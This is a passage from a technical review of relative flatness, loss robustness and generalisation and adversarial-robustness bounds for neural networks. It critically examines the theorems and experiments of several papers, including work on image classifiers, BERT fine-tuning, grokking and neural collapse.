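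The labels are constant and the loss is flat around the training features, so κ = 0. The distribution of features on new data does not depend on n and can be as smooth as one likes, so C₁ and C₂ don't change with n. The bound therefore tends to zero as n grows, while the gap stays at 1. Xu and Mannor's bound fails in the same way if one draws the cells after seeing the training data.

One can avoid this by training φ on one half of the data and the head on the other. Then φ does not depend on the second half, so the theorem applies with n equal to the size of that half. The theorem also applies if one takes a network trained on different data, freezes its feature extractor and trains only a new head.

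### Labels, layers and densities

Theorem 6 needs three more things that Xu and Mannor's theorem does not.

**A correct label for every feature vector.** The assumption that every feature vector has exactly one correct label rules out images on which competent people would disagree and features that have lost information needed for the task. Feature vectors that no input produces can be given any label without breaking the identity, because changing the label changes F and Rep by equal and opposite amounts. But density estimation requires each feature vector z to have a single loss L(z), whichever cloud it belongs to. In loss robustness the label is part of the example, so the same input can occur with different labels.

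For the earlier network with 784 inputs and layers of 512, 128, 16 and 8 neurons, the theorem gives five bounds, one at the inputs and one at each layer. For n = 50,000, the factor n^(−2/(4+m)) is 0.97 at the inputs and 0.96, 0.85, 0.34 and 0.16 at the successive layers. The values of κ, C₁ and C₂ also differ between layers. If all the feature extractors were fixed in advance, one could take the lowest of the five bounds by allowing each a failure probability of η/5, which multiplies the C₂ term by √5.

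A narrow layer has a better factor, but the assumption about labels is harder to satisfy there. If two inputs with different labels have the same eight features, no head can classify both correctly, so the theorem does not apply at that layer.

The theorem requires the feature vectors to have a smooth density, but many real feature vectors have no density at all. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 for a sizeable share of inputs, which puts positive probability on a single value. If an earlier layer has fewer neurons than the chosen one, the feature vectors all lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the feature space. Even a smooth density is not enough, because the theorem also requires the average of ‖φ(x)‖⁻ᵐ to be finite. The clouds shrink in proportion to the length of the feature vector, so near the origin they become very small and very tall, which makes the sampling noise infinite unless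 the density falls to zero there. The proof also uses the volume of the region that contains the features, so that volume must be finite. A normal distribution fails both conditions, since it has positive density at the origin and extends without limit. An argument based on cells needs only the probability of each cell, which every distribution provides.

### Cells in a feature space

Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the vagueness of "feature", and they call Petzka and colleagues' generalisation gap non-standard. The gap is the usual one, expected risk minus empirical risk, but Petzka and colleagues split it in an unusual way. Zou and colleagues also use features in their own experiment, even though they consider the term vague.

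To build their cells, they multiply each input x by a random projection matrix A with three rows and cut the resulting three-dimensional space into small cubes, so Ax is a feature vector with m = 3. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, the source of the method, explicitly allows replacing the original data points with any fixed function of them. Cells in a feature space are therefore compatible with loss robustness, provided the features don't depend on the training sample.

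The same paper's second method uses unlabelled data. It sets aside some of the training inputs without their labels and assigns every other input to the nearest of these. The resulting cells follow the shape of the data, and the bound remains valid because the cells don't depend on the labelled examples used in the training loss. The bound would also remain valid with a feature extractor trained on separate data.

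Random projection solves the problem of counting cells. On standard image collections with about 60,000 training images, the paper reports 100 cells, of which fewer than 30 are occupied. With M = 1 and η = 0.05, Xu and Mannor's concentration term is about 0.05. Splitting the cells by ten classes as well raises it to about 0.15.

But it leaves ε(S) large. Zou and colleagues draw the entries of A uniformly between 0 and 1 and scale each row to sum to 1, so each of the three features is a weighted average of the inputs. For an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, all three averages usually lie within about 0.02 of the image's overall brightness. If the cubes are 0.1 wide, the cells mostly sort images by brightness. A cell for the digit 7 then contains nearly every image of a certain brightness, whatever it depicts, paired with the label 7. Any useful classifier gets some of these pairs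 wrong, so with a loss of 0 or 1, one correctly classified training image in the cell makes ε(S) equal to 1. This doesn't affect the 2022 paper's comparison of the old and new bounds, because ε(S) is the same in both.

The cells can instead be drawn in the network's own feature space. The loss depends on an input only through φ(x) and the label, so two examples with the same label and nearly the same features have nearly the same loss, as long as the head is not too sensitive. This keeps ε(S) small even if φ reacts strongly to small changes in the input. But if φ was trained on the same sample, the cells depend on that sample and the theorem no longer applies.

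A feature extractor trained on other data and then frozen gives a small ε(S) without this dependence on the sample. The number of cells still grows exponentially with m, so the feature space must have few dimensions or the data must occupy few cells. Under either condition, a bound can combine features with loss robustness. The main obstacle is therefore dependence on the sample, which a more precise definition of "feature" would not remove.

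### When the worst case does not apply

Petzka and colleagues intend Theorem 6 to explain why flatness correlates with generalisation, not to serve as a practical guarantee. They point out that their bound has no term for the complexity of the model class, so it remains meaningful for models that can fit random labels. But if the labels really are random, they are not locally constant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small generalisation gap. Having no complexity term is an advantage over uniform convergence but not over loss robustness, because Xu and Mannor's bound doesn't have one either.

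They also consider the slow rate unavoidable for a bound with such weak assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning method does well on every distribution, and Theorem 6 must cover every distribution that meets its mild conditions. Mikhail Belkin and others derived a consistent rate for a method that interpolates between nearest neighbours. For a particular distribution and sample, representativeness can be much smaller than the worst case.

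Clouds shaped to fit the data could reduce it further, since feature vectors may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and round clouds fit such data badly. In a separate theorem, Petzka and colleagues allow clouds of any shape that comes from matrices of norm at most δ, and take the shape with the lowest representativeness. The curvature term then uses maximal relative flatness instead of κ. This theorem leaves representativeness as an unknown quantity, so it has no failure probability and no rate in n.

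They ran an experiment with artificial data to illustrate how small representativeness can be. They drew feature vectors from four normal distributions, two for each class, and varied the distance between the centres. Each vector had six informative features and two linear combinations of those six. They trained a linear head on the features with ridge regression. They then drew the weights of a four-layer feature extractor at random and ran it backwards to find inputs that would produce the features.

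They then estimated representativeness from the sample itself by repeatedly splitting the 600 examples, fitting a density estimate to one part and measuring its error on the rest. Adding relative flatness gave an approximate bound that stayed close to the true generalisation gap and fell as the classes moved further apart. For comparison, the worst-case factor for 600 examples and eight features is 0.34 before multiplying by the constants. Petzka and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is technically no longer a bound.

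The experiment supports the claim that the worst case can be far too pessimistic, but its conditions were favourable. Round clouds suit data from a few normal distributions, and there were only eight features. Strictly, Theorem 6 doesn't apply, because vectors that vary in only six directions have no density in eight dimensions. Most importantly, the feature extractor had random, untrained weights, so its features did not depend on the sample. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the approximation works for learned features.

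The estimate also needs held-out data, which one could instead use to bound the expected risk directly. If a third of the 600 examples are held out and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss on those 200 examples bounds the expected risk to within about 0.09 at η = 0.05. This bound doesn't require a density, locally constant labels or a choice of layer, but it doesn't explain why the gap is large or small.

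## Whether robustness to feature changes protects against input changes

The generalisation bounds concern the average loss on new inputs from the data distribution, whereas an adversary looks for the worst input close to a given one. How much a change to the input raises the loss depends on how far the change moves the features φ(x) and on how much the loss responds to that movement. Feature robustness in a hidden layer measures only the second of these.

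### From input to features to loss

The Lipschitz constant of φ limits the movement. It is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for all inputs x and x′. If L is 1,000, a small step in the input can become a step up to 1,000 times as long in feature space, though φ may stretch most steps far less.

For example, a classifier's head might use its two features directly as the logits for two classes, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If a training input of class 1 has features (10, 0), the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995. The loss is then 0.00005, and κ is only 0.009. Moving the feature vector by 10% of its length in the worst direction raises the loss to just 0.0002.

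Two extractors can both give this input the features (10, 0) but respond differently when it changes. When the input moves a distance t in some direction, up to 0.01, the first extractor gives (10 − t, t) and the second gives (10 − 1,000t, 1,000t). Their Lipschitz constants along this path are about 1.4 and 1,400. After a step of 0.01, the loss with the first extractor is still 0.00005. With the second, the features are (0, 10), the model assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class, and the loss is 10. The two networks have the same head and the same κ at the feature layer, so κ distinguishes them only at the input layer, where it differs by a factor of a million.

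The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For ten layers that each at most double distances, this limit is 1,024, but the true value may be much lower because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) describes global Lipschitz constants as too coarse to be meaningful for deep networks and local ones as requiring too much computation to estimate accurately. Forcing the global constant to be small often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

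### A radius within which the loss stays nearly constant

Walter and colleagues combine the two steps into one guarantee. They call a model (δ, ε)-robust at an example (x, y) if

ℓ(f(ξ), y) − ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ ε for every input ξ within distance δ of x

The label y is assumed to stay fixed while the input changes. *FAM* (2023), which proposes a training method that penalises relative flatness, notes that the definition of an adversarial example already depends on locally constant labels. The assumption is therefore easier to accept for changes to the input than for changes in a hidden layer.

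Limiting the loss is not quite the same as limiting changed predictions. With cross-entropy and ten classes, the prediction is wrong if the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and right if the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but it can be either between these values.

For the flatness of the head, Walter and colleagues use ‖w‖² · tr(H), the upper bound on κ that Opazo criticises. Call it κ⁺. For one example and the last layer of weights, it has the closed form

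κ⁺ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j. The sum is small when the model is confident. In the example above, κ⁺ is 0.018, twice κ. The full κ would also work in their argument, because the curvature in any single direction can't exceed the trace.

Suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L and ‖φ(x)‖ is at least r. An input change of length δ then moves the features by at most Lδ, so relative to the length of φ(x) the movement is some Δ ≤ Lδ/r. One can write the new features as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x) for an orthogonal matrix A, and the key identity of Petzka and colleagues turns this into a change ΔwA in the weights. A second-order expansion gives

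increase in loss ≤ Δ · ‖w‖ · ‖gradient‖ + ½Δ²κ⁺ + remainder

The quadratic term covers the worst direction instead of the average one, so, unlike in Theorem 5, it is not divided by the feature dimension m.

The remainder depends on the third derivatives of the loss in the weights. Each is a product of three feature values and a factor that depends on the probabilities. Walter and colleagues assume inputs of length at most 1, which limits the feature values to about L, and bound the third-derivative term by ¼kmL³ for k classes. They then set the gradient to zero, as at a minimum, and get

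increase in loss ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²) · κ⁺ + (δ³ / 24r³) · kmL⁶

Setting the right side equal to ε gives the radius. If the quadratic term dominates, δ is about (r/L) · √(2ε/κ⁺), so a quarter of the sharpness doubles the radius. (The paper's printed formula has a cube root of κ⁺ instead, because of a slip in solving the cubic equation.) As κ⁺ tends to zero, the radius does not grow without limit but approaches

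δ = (r/L) · (24ε / (kmL³))^(1/3)

Dividing the feature-space radius r by L gives a radius in input space. The ball of radius r around φ(x) corresponds to an irregular region around x, wide in the directions that φ compresses and narrow in those it stretches. The radius r/L is limited by the narrowest direction, so it can understate how far the input can move in other directions without leaving the region.

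For a network with k = 10, m = 512, r = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.5, the limiting radius is about 0.0013, and it falls with the square of L. A common attack on CIFAR-10 changes each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8/255, which can move the image a distance of up to 1.74. Walter and colleagues use the bound to show which quantities matter and do not present it as a practical guarantee.

Dropping the gradient is another weak point, because the gradient for a single example need not be zero at a minimum of the average loss. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong classes. In the two-class example, moving the features by 1% of their length towards the wrong class raises the loss by about 0.000007, nearly all of it from the first-order term. Dropping the gradient hardly matters for such a confident prediction, but it does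 matter when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7.

### Flattening a network without retraining it

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues multiply the last layer's weights by a factor s, which multiplies every logit by s and changes no prediction. With s above 1, the model becomes more confident. It also becomes flatter once s is large enough, because ‖w‖² grows only as s² while Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) shrinks exponentially.

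They trained four types of image network on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and report mainly on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss while staying within a set distance of the original input. Against a deliberately weak version of this attack, with 25 steps of 0.001, the network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly. As they raised s from 0.25 to 50, the increases in loss shrank towards zero.

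The loss rose less smoothly on individual images. At s = 50, it stayed almost constant for a number of steps and then rose steeply. Walter and colleagues call the flat part a basin. Basins tended to be wider for images whose κ⁺ was lower before modification, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

A two-class model explains the pattern. If the correct class leads by d logits, the loss after scaling by s is ln(1 + e^(−sd)). For a lead of 1, raising s from 1 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. For a deficit of 1, it raises the loss from 1.31 to 10. Scaling therefore flattens the loss on the correct side of the decision boundary and steepens it on the other. It doesn't move the boundary, so the distance at which an adversary can change the prediction is the same for every s.

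The same scaling shows that the bound fails as written. For a correctly classified x, both κ⁺ and the gradient tend to zero as s grows, and the cubic term does not contain w, so the bound approaches a constant. But if the model misclassifies some input within distance δ of x, the loss there grows in proportion to s and eventually exceeds that constant. The cubic term needs a factor of ‖w‖³, because the weights change by ΔwA, whose length is proportional to ‖w‖. With this factor, the limiting radius shrinks as 1/‖w‖, so flattening a network by scaling it doesn't guarantee a fixed radius.

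Walter and colleagues also ran the stronger attack, with ten steps and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy under attack was 0% at s = 1. At s = 100 it was 93%, the same as on unmodified images. Every scaled network still misclassified the adversarial images made at s = 1, because scaling changes no prediction, but the attack failed to find them at s = 100. Walter and colleagues attribute this failure to the flat loss surface. Rounding probably contributes, because this kind of attack normally uses only the signs of the gradient, and even a small gradient has a sign. A lead of 10 logits becomes 1,000 at s = 100, and a computer rounds e^(−1,000) to zero, so the gradient can become exactly zero.

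### Flat regions where the model is confidently wrong

Along the stronger attack on the unscaled network, κ⁺ first rises to a peak and then falls almost to zero, while the loss ends up high. Walter and colleagues call the flat region at the end the Uncanny Valley. The two-class example with the stretching extractor follows the same course:

| Input step t | Features | Probability of the correct class | Loss | κ |
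|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |
| 0.0025 | (7.5, 2.5) | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.83 |
| 0.005 | (5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 0.0075 | (2.5, 7.5) | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | (0, 10) | 0.00005 | 10.00 | 0.009 |

κ peaks at the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Beyond it, κ falls again because the model assigns high probability to the wrong class. κ doesn't distinguish confident correct predictions from confident wrong ones because the correct label does not appear in its closed form. Relabelling the training input as class 2 would raise its loss from 0.00005 to 10 but leave κ unchanged.

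Other curvature measures have the same problem if they multiply a power of the Hessian's size by a power of the weights' size, because the Hessian shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. Walter and colleagues also prove that the Hessian vanishes as the model grows more confident for several other losses, including squared error on the probabilities. Their proof does not cover label smoothing, which gives every class a small target probability.

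They argue that measuring the last layer is enough, because in a ReLU network all the curvature comes from the loss and passes backwards through linear maps. If the Hessian is zero at the last layer, it is zero at every earlier layer. But the weights in between can magnify a small Hessian. Sharpness rose and fell at all five layers they examined in the image network WideResNet-28-4, but the plots run to about 40 at the last of these layers and about 1,500 four layers earlier. They found similar rises and falls in some attacks on the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The argument about layers doesn't extend to those models, because attention can add curvature.

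Unusually low sharpness can reveal an adversarial input. A single threshold on κ⁺ separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. Walter and colleagues call this result preliminary. An attacker who knew the threshold could evade detection by stopping just past the decision boundary, where κ⁺ is not unusually low.

### Data augmentation and changes to the weights

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images with the labels unchanged. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, AAAI 2026) links such input changes to changes in all the network's weights. Its Theorem 1 makes this link approximately for the whole network, whereas the key identity makes it exactly for one layer.

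The theorem uses the matrices of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the inputs, Jₓ, and the weights, J_θ. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches different directions, and the largest singular value of Jₓ is a local Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For every input change of length γ, some weight change has the same effect on the output for that example, with length at most

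γ · (largest singular value of Jₓ) / (smallest singular value of J_θ)

For every weight change there is likewise an equivalent input change, with the roles of the two matrices exchanged.

In a 2025 preprint, Yoo and Yoon prove their result by treating the network as linear in both its inputs and its weights and assuming that Jₓ and J_θ have full rank. On CIFAR-100, they measured singular values from 0.20 to 13.48 for Jₓ and from 4.55 to 52.56 for J_θ. Matching an input change of length 0.1 then takes a weight change of at most 0.30. Matching a weight change of 0.1 may take an input change of 26, almost half the diagonal of the space of possible CIFAR-100 images. A linear approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance.

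The matching weight change can also differ between examples, whereas flatness concerns the average loss when all examples share the same weight change. Even if the average loss over 50,000 examples stays below 0.0001 at every nearby setting of the weights, the loss on one example could be nearly 5. Flat weights therefore guarantee robustness to input changes only if the loss is exactly zero throughout the neighbourhood.

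Yoo and Yoon's Theorem 2 compares models with zero loss on the original data to models with zero loss on the augmented data. It assumes that the augmentation has a positive probability density everywhere within some radius of each original image. They call a minimum b-flat if the average loss does not change at all when the weights move by up to b. The theorem states that the smallest b among the augmented models is at least as large as the smallest b among the others, so it compares the sharpest possible solutions rather than the ones that training finds. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function, including one with zero loss at the training points and positive loss everywhere else, for which b is 0.

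Theorem 3 bounds the risk on a shifted distribution by the loss on the augmented data, a distance between the two distributions and a complexity term. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If attacked images never occur as clean ones, this distance is 1, and the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. The complexity term contains the number of weights. With two million weights and 50,000 examples, the term is above 5 even if the weight space is only twice as wide as the flat region.

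The experiments are more informative than the bound. Yoo and Yoon trained networks with five augmentation methods and compared them with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training | Augmented images within 0.5 of the original | Error on corrupted images | Error under attack, total length 0.5 | Error under attack, 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 30.5% | 77.6% | 98.5% |
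| AugMix | 9.6% | 15.2% | 70.8% | 99.1% |
| RandAugment | 3.9% | 19.7% | 76.2% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 10.6% | 65.8% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.9% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The three methods that produce some images close to the originals gave flatter minima than ordinary training in all six comparisons (three measures on each of the two CIFAR collections). DeepAugment did so in three and StyleAug in two. The same three methods also reduced errors on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, and under the attack with a total length of 0.5. PixMix had the lowest errors on both, although it produced the fewest nearby images of the three, so more nearby images did not always mean more robustness. None of the three helped against the larger per-pixel attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet collection, AugMix improved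 all three flatness measures but raised the error under an attack of length 0.25 from 57.8% to 61.8%.

The measured distances can't show that the theorem's condition holds. The condition requires a positive density throughout a ball, which means that the augmentation can move an image in all 3,072 of its dimensions. Methods that combine a few standard image operations reach only a small set of directions, however close to the original the results stay, and an adversary can choose a direction outside that set. This may be why the flatter networks resist ordinary corruptions much better than they resist attacks.

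### Loss robustness and the size of its cells

Loss robustness applies directly to the inputs, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. However, it protects a training image only against changes that stay within that image's cell.

The difficulty is that the cells are large. With 50,000 training examples, a grid that keeps Xu and Mannor's bound informative can halve the ranges of only 15 of an image's 3,072 values. Each cell then has a diagonal of about 55, more than 100 times the attack's length of 0.5. It contains images of every kind, so ε(S) is large for any useful classifier. We can infer little about adversarial examples from a large ε(S), because the image that makes it large may be far from the training image.

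Smaller cells bring the definition closer to the scale of an attack but leave most images near an edge. If each pixel value's range is split into 32 intervals, each about as wide as the 8/255 attack, a randomly placed image is on average about 0.000005 from the nearest edge. A tiny change to one pixel value moves the image into another cell, where Xu and Mannor's definition applies only if that cell also contains a training example.

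Adversarial robustness implies loss robustness. If the loss changes by at most ε within distance 0.5 of every training image, a grid of cells with diagonals of at most 0.5 satisfies Xu and Mannor's definition with the same ε. But this grid has about 10^6,283 cells, even before splitting them by label. With ten classes, a loss of 0 or 1 and 50,000 examples, the concentration term exceeds 1 even in the later bound that counts only occupied cells. A network could therefore resist every attack within distance 0.5 of its training images, and this grid would still give no informative generalisation bound.

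## Measurements on trained networks

Researchers have mostly tested these theories by training many networks, calculating relative flatness κ for each, and checking whether the networks with a lower κ do better on new data. The results mostly favour κ, but some have simpler explanations.

### κ and the generalisation gap

In 2021, Petzka and colleagues tested whether flatness predicts generalisation only when labels are locally constant. They used the same kind of artificial data as in their density-estimation experiment. Moving the centres of the normal distributions further apart makes it less likely that two nearby points have different labels. For each distance, they drew 100 datasets, trained on 500 points from each, and used another 4,500 to estimate the generalisation gap. The correlation between κ and the gap grew as the centres moved apart. When labels were not locally constant,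 there was no correlation.

The theory predicts this result, but moving the centres changes more than the labels. Petzka and colleagues note that closer classes are harder to learn and make a random sample less representative. Since the gap is the sum of representativeness and feature robustness, a larger and more variable representativeness term would weaken the correlation even if the labels were locally constant. A cleaner test would keep the feature vectors fixed and change only the labels, for example by flipping them in small patches of feature space.

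Their second experiment used real images. They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights, batch sizes, learning rates and optimisers, and kept the combinations that reached a training loss below 0.1. This gave 110 minima. For each one they compared the gap with κ and with four rival measures:

- the trace of the Hessian
- the Fisher–Rao norm, which weighs the network's weights by their effect on its output
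- a flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which considers the average loss under random changes to the weights
- the ordinary norm of the weights

κ had the strongest correlation with the gap and the Fisher–Rao norm the weakest. Petzka and colleagues show the results as scatter plots, and their text ranks the measures without giving correlation coefficients.

Petzka and colleagues ran each combination of settings ten times, so the 110 minima come from about 11 combinations. If runs with the same settings have similar values of κ and similar gaps, the plot contains closer to 11 independent points than 110. A correlation across so few settings could come from another difference between them, such as the learning rate.

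One feature of the design does make the comparison fairer. For a well-fitted classifier, κ depends heavily on the training loss. With two classes, the closed form for one example reduces to

κ = ‖φ(x)‖² · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² · p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. When p is close to 1, p(1 − p) is nearly the same as the loss, −ln p. At p = 0.95, for example, they are 0.048 and 0.051. κ is then roughly the training loss multiplied by the squared sizes of the features and the weight difference. Training every network to a similar loss removes much of the variation that comes from the loss alone.

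Petzka and colleagues then rescaled the layers of the trained networks by random factors between 5 and 25, without changing what the networks compute. κ and the Fisher–Rao norm stayed the same, while the correlations for the other three measures dropped substantially. This confirms the invariance they had already proved, but it doesn't show that κ predicts better on trained networks that haven't been rescaled, because ordinary training need not produce such large imbalances between layers.

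### Accuracy on shifted data

Zou and colleagues looked for a link between κ and accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. They used three image collections:

| Data | What shifts | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | Handwritten digits rotated by six angles, with one angle left out of training | Four training methods with six random seeds each |
| PACS | 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles, with one style left out of training | 60 for each left-out style |
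| Camelyon17 | 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, with one hospital reserved for testing | 18 |

In all three cases they report that sharper networks tend to be less accurate on the shifted data. They call the correlation clear, but again they show it only in plots and give no coefficients in the text. With 18 independent networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of −0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to −0.18. The PACS experiment is more informative because it uses 60 networks, which lowers the threshold to about 0.25.

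Zou and colleagues adjusted their results before combining them in one plot. For PACS, they aligned the four styles by average accuracy, which is reasonable because some styles are harder than others for any network. For RotatedMNIST, they pooled the four middle angles and aligned the scale of κ across training methods, explaining that different methods produce features of different sizes.

The second adjustment, rescaling, removes some of the evidence. If one method gave κ values a hundred times as large as another's but the same accuracy, κ would be a poor guide for choosing between them, and rescaling would hide this. It is also surprising that rescaling is needed, because κ doesn't change when one layer's scale compensates for another's. The methods' networks may differ in confidence, which does affect κ. Part of the difference could also come from the calculation, because Zou and colleagues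 define sharpness as ‖w‖² · tr(H), which equals κ for a model with one output but is only an upper bound on κ for a classifier with several.

They also plot each training method and angle separately, with 12 runs in each panel, and report the same inverse relationship throughout. These panels don't depend on the rescaling. However, with so few runs, a correlation in a single panel has to exceed about 0.58 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

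Another possible explanation is that some of these networks are more accurate overall. Zou and colleagues cite work by John Miller and others on the strong correlation between accuracy on shifted and unshifted data. If a lower κ goes with higher accuracy on unshifted data, it will usually go with higher accuracy on shifted data too, even if flatness doesn't protect against the shift. Comparing networks with the same accuracy on unshifted data would test whether flatness itself helps.

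### Training for a smaller κ

A correlation can't show whether lowering κ improves a network. *FAM* tests this by adding λκ to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and κ comes from the penultimate layer. The comparison includes ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a popular method that minimises the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. The test accuracies in percent were:

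| Data | Ordinary training | SAM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.53 | 95.61 | 95.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.48 | 85.72 | 87.20 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.72 | 97.84 | 97.81 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.57 | 94.99 | 94.60 |

Only the gain on CIFAR-100 is large. On CIFAR-10, the improvement over ordinary training amounts to nine images out of 10,000. On FashionMNIST, the improvement is 0.03 points, well within the reported spread of 0.28 for ordinary training. For CIFAR-100, the researchers fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet and chose the training settings separately, which they didn't do for the other collections. Some of the gain may come from those settings.

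They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the penalty, average accuracy over five runs rose from 67.4% to 69.8%, a gain of a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The penalty had no effect until they set λ to three million.

In a third test, a small network had to reconstruct complete skulls from damaged ones. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between two shapes and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.646 to 0.718 with the penalty. But *FAM* reports that at the two highest values of λ, which also score 0.718, the network produces the same skull for every input.

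The same thing may have happened at λ = 0.02, which *FAM* treats as a properly regularised setting. The researchers tested each skull with two kinds of damage, and at this λ the average scores for the two kinds all agree to four decimal places. This would be very unlikely if the output depended on the damage. A network that ignores its input is perfectly robust, and in this test it also scores higher than the unpenalised network, so a higher score isn't good evidence that flatness helps with reconstruction.

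The main results include accuracies but not the κ of the trained networks, so readers can't check how much the penalty lowered it. κ can fall because a classifier becomes more confident, even if none of its predictions change, as in the scaling experiment by Walter and colleagues. If training lowers κ mostly in this way, κ could fall substantially with little effect on accuracy.

### Grokking and neural collapse

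*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* tests the opposite intervention, training networks to be sharp. It starts from grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after memorising its training data, often tens or hundreds of thousands of training steps later. This delay lets researchers distinguish the properties that appear with memorisation from those that appear with generalisation.

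The study compares flatness with neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in the training of a classifier. The penultimate-layer features of each class move closer to their class mean, and the means spread out at equal distances and angles around a common centre. The weight row for each class lines up with that class's mean, and the classifier in effect picks the nearest mean. To measure collapse, the researchers add the spreads within each pair of classes and divide by twice the squared distance between the two means. They then sum the results over all pairs, and a low total indicates collapse.

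The first network was a small transformer trained on arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by p. Half of the examples were used for training, and each of three runs lasted a million steps. The collapse measure was already falling while the network memorised the training examples, but relative flatness stayed high until around the time generalisation began, when it dropped sharply.

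This timing fits the view that flatness matters more, but an estimate of the representativeness error also improved as accuracy on new data began to rise, and it reached zero when that accuracy reached 100%. The grokking runs therefore can't separate the effects of the two terms in Petzka and colleagues' decomposition.

#### Preventing collapse

To test whether networks must collapse to generalise, the researchers trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewards a high collapse measure, which means less collapse. The measure rose during most of training, yet accuracy on new images and relative flatness stayed about the same as in ordinary training. This is strong evidence that collapse isn't necessary, since one counterexample is enough.

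This result comes from a network with a modest accuracy of about 78%. Accuracy reached 94% with random cropping and flipping of the training images and a version of ResNet-18 better suited to small images. But the same term no longer prevented collapse in that network, so the result doesn't yet extend to it.

The study also proves that collapse can lead to flatness. Suppose there are k classes, the class means lie at distance M from their common centre, and the weight rows are c times the centred means. Then

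κ ≤ c²k³M⁴ · e^(−a) / (1 + (k − 1)e^(−a))², with a = cM²k/(k − 1)

For k = 10 and M = 1, the bound is about 21 at c = 1 and about 0.00009 at c = 20. Collapse arranges the features so that larger weights make every training prediction more confident, and cross-entropy training favors larger weights. This may explain why collapse and flatness so often occur together, even though collapse itself doesn't make κ small.

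#### Preventing flatness

For the main intervention, the researchers subtracted a multiple of a flatness measure from the loss, so that training rewarded sharpness. They used κ⁺, Walter and colleagues' upper bound on κ, averaged over examples. Without limits, training could increase κ⁺ indefinitely by enlarging the features and weights. The researchers therefore set the length of every feature vector to 1 and capped ‖w‖. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, on a 100-class part of ImageNet, and on SST-5, a set of sentences with five sentiment classes. All the networks still reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training data. The last column of the table follows from the caps:

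| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, sharpness rewarded | κ⁺, sharpness rewarded | Highest possible κ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

When the researchers removed the reward for sharpness partway through training, accuracy on new data rose to about the level of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, κ⁺ fell from 2,210 to 1.91. The researchers compare this late improvement to grokking and conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, although in the abstract they call it only "potentially necessary".

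The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers changed several other things at the same time. On CIFAR-10, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 and then gradually lowered it, added weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and stopped fixing the length of the features. Weight decay and a high learning rate can improve generalisation without any change in the sharpness term. A control run could make the same changes but keep the reward for sharpness.

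The drop in accuracy before the recovery doesn't have this problem, but its cause is uncertain. The values of κ⁺ are close to the highest possible, which, with ‖w‖ capped, requires the network's probabilities to be nearly uniform. On CIFAR-10, a κ⁺ of 2,210 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.22 for the top class if all examples are alike and the other nine classes share the rest equally. The training term uses a softened version of the network's probabilities, and if the reported κ⁺ does too, the unsoftened probability is about 0.42. Rewarding sharpness therefore also keeps the class scores close together, so the network might generalise worse because of its small margins.

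The study's additional runs are also evidence against flatness being strictly necessary for good generalisation. With a tenth of the reward on CIFAR-10, the sharpness measure stayed high but accuracy ended only slightly below 78%. With a lower cap on the weights, accuracy was about 75%. The researchers acknowledge that a moderate reward can lead to sharp minima without much loss of accuracy.
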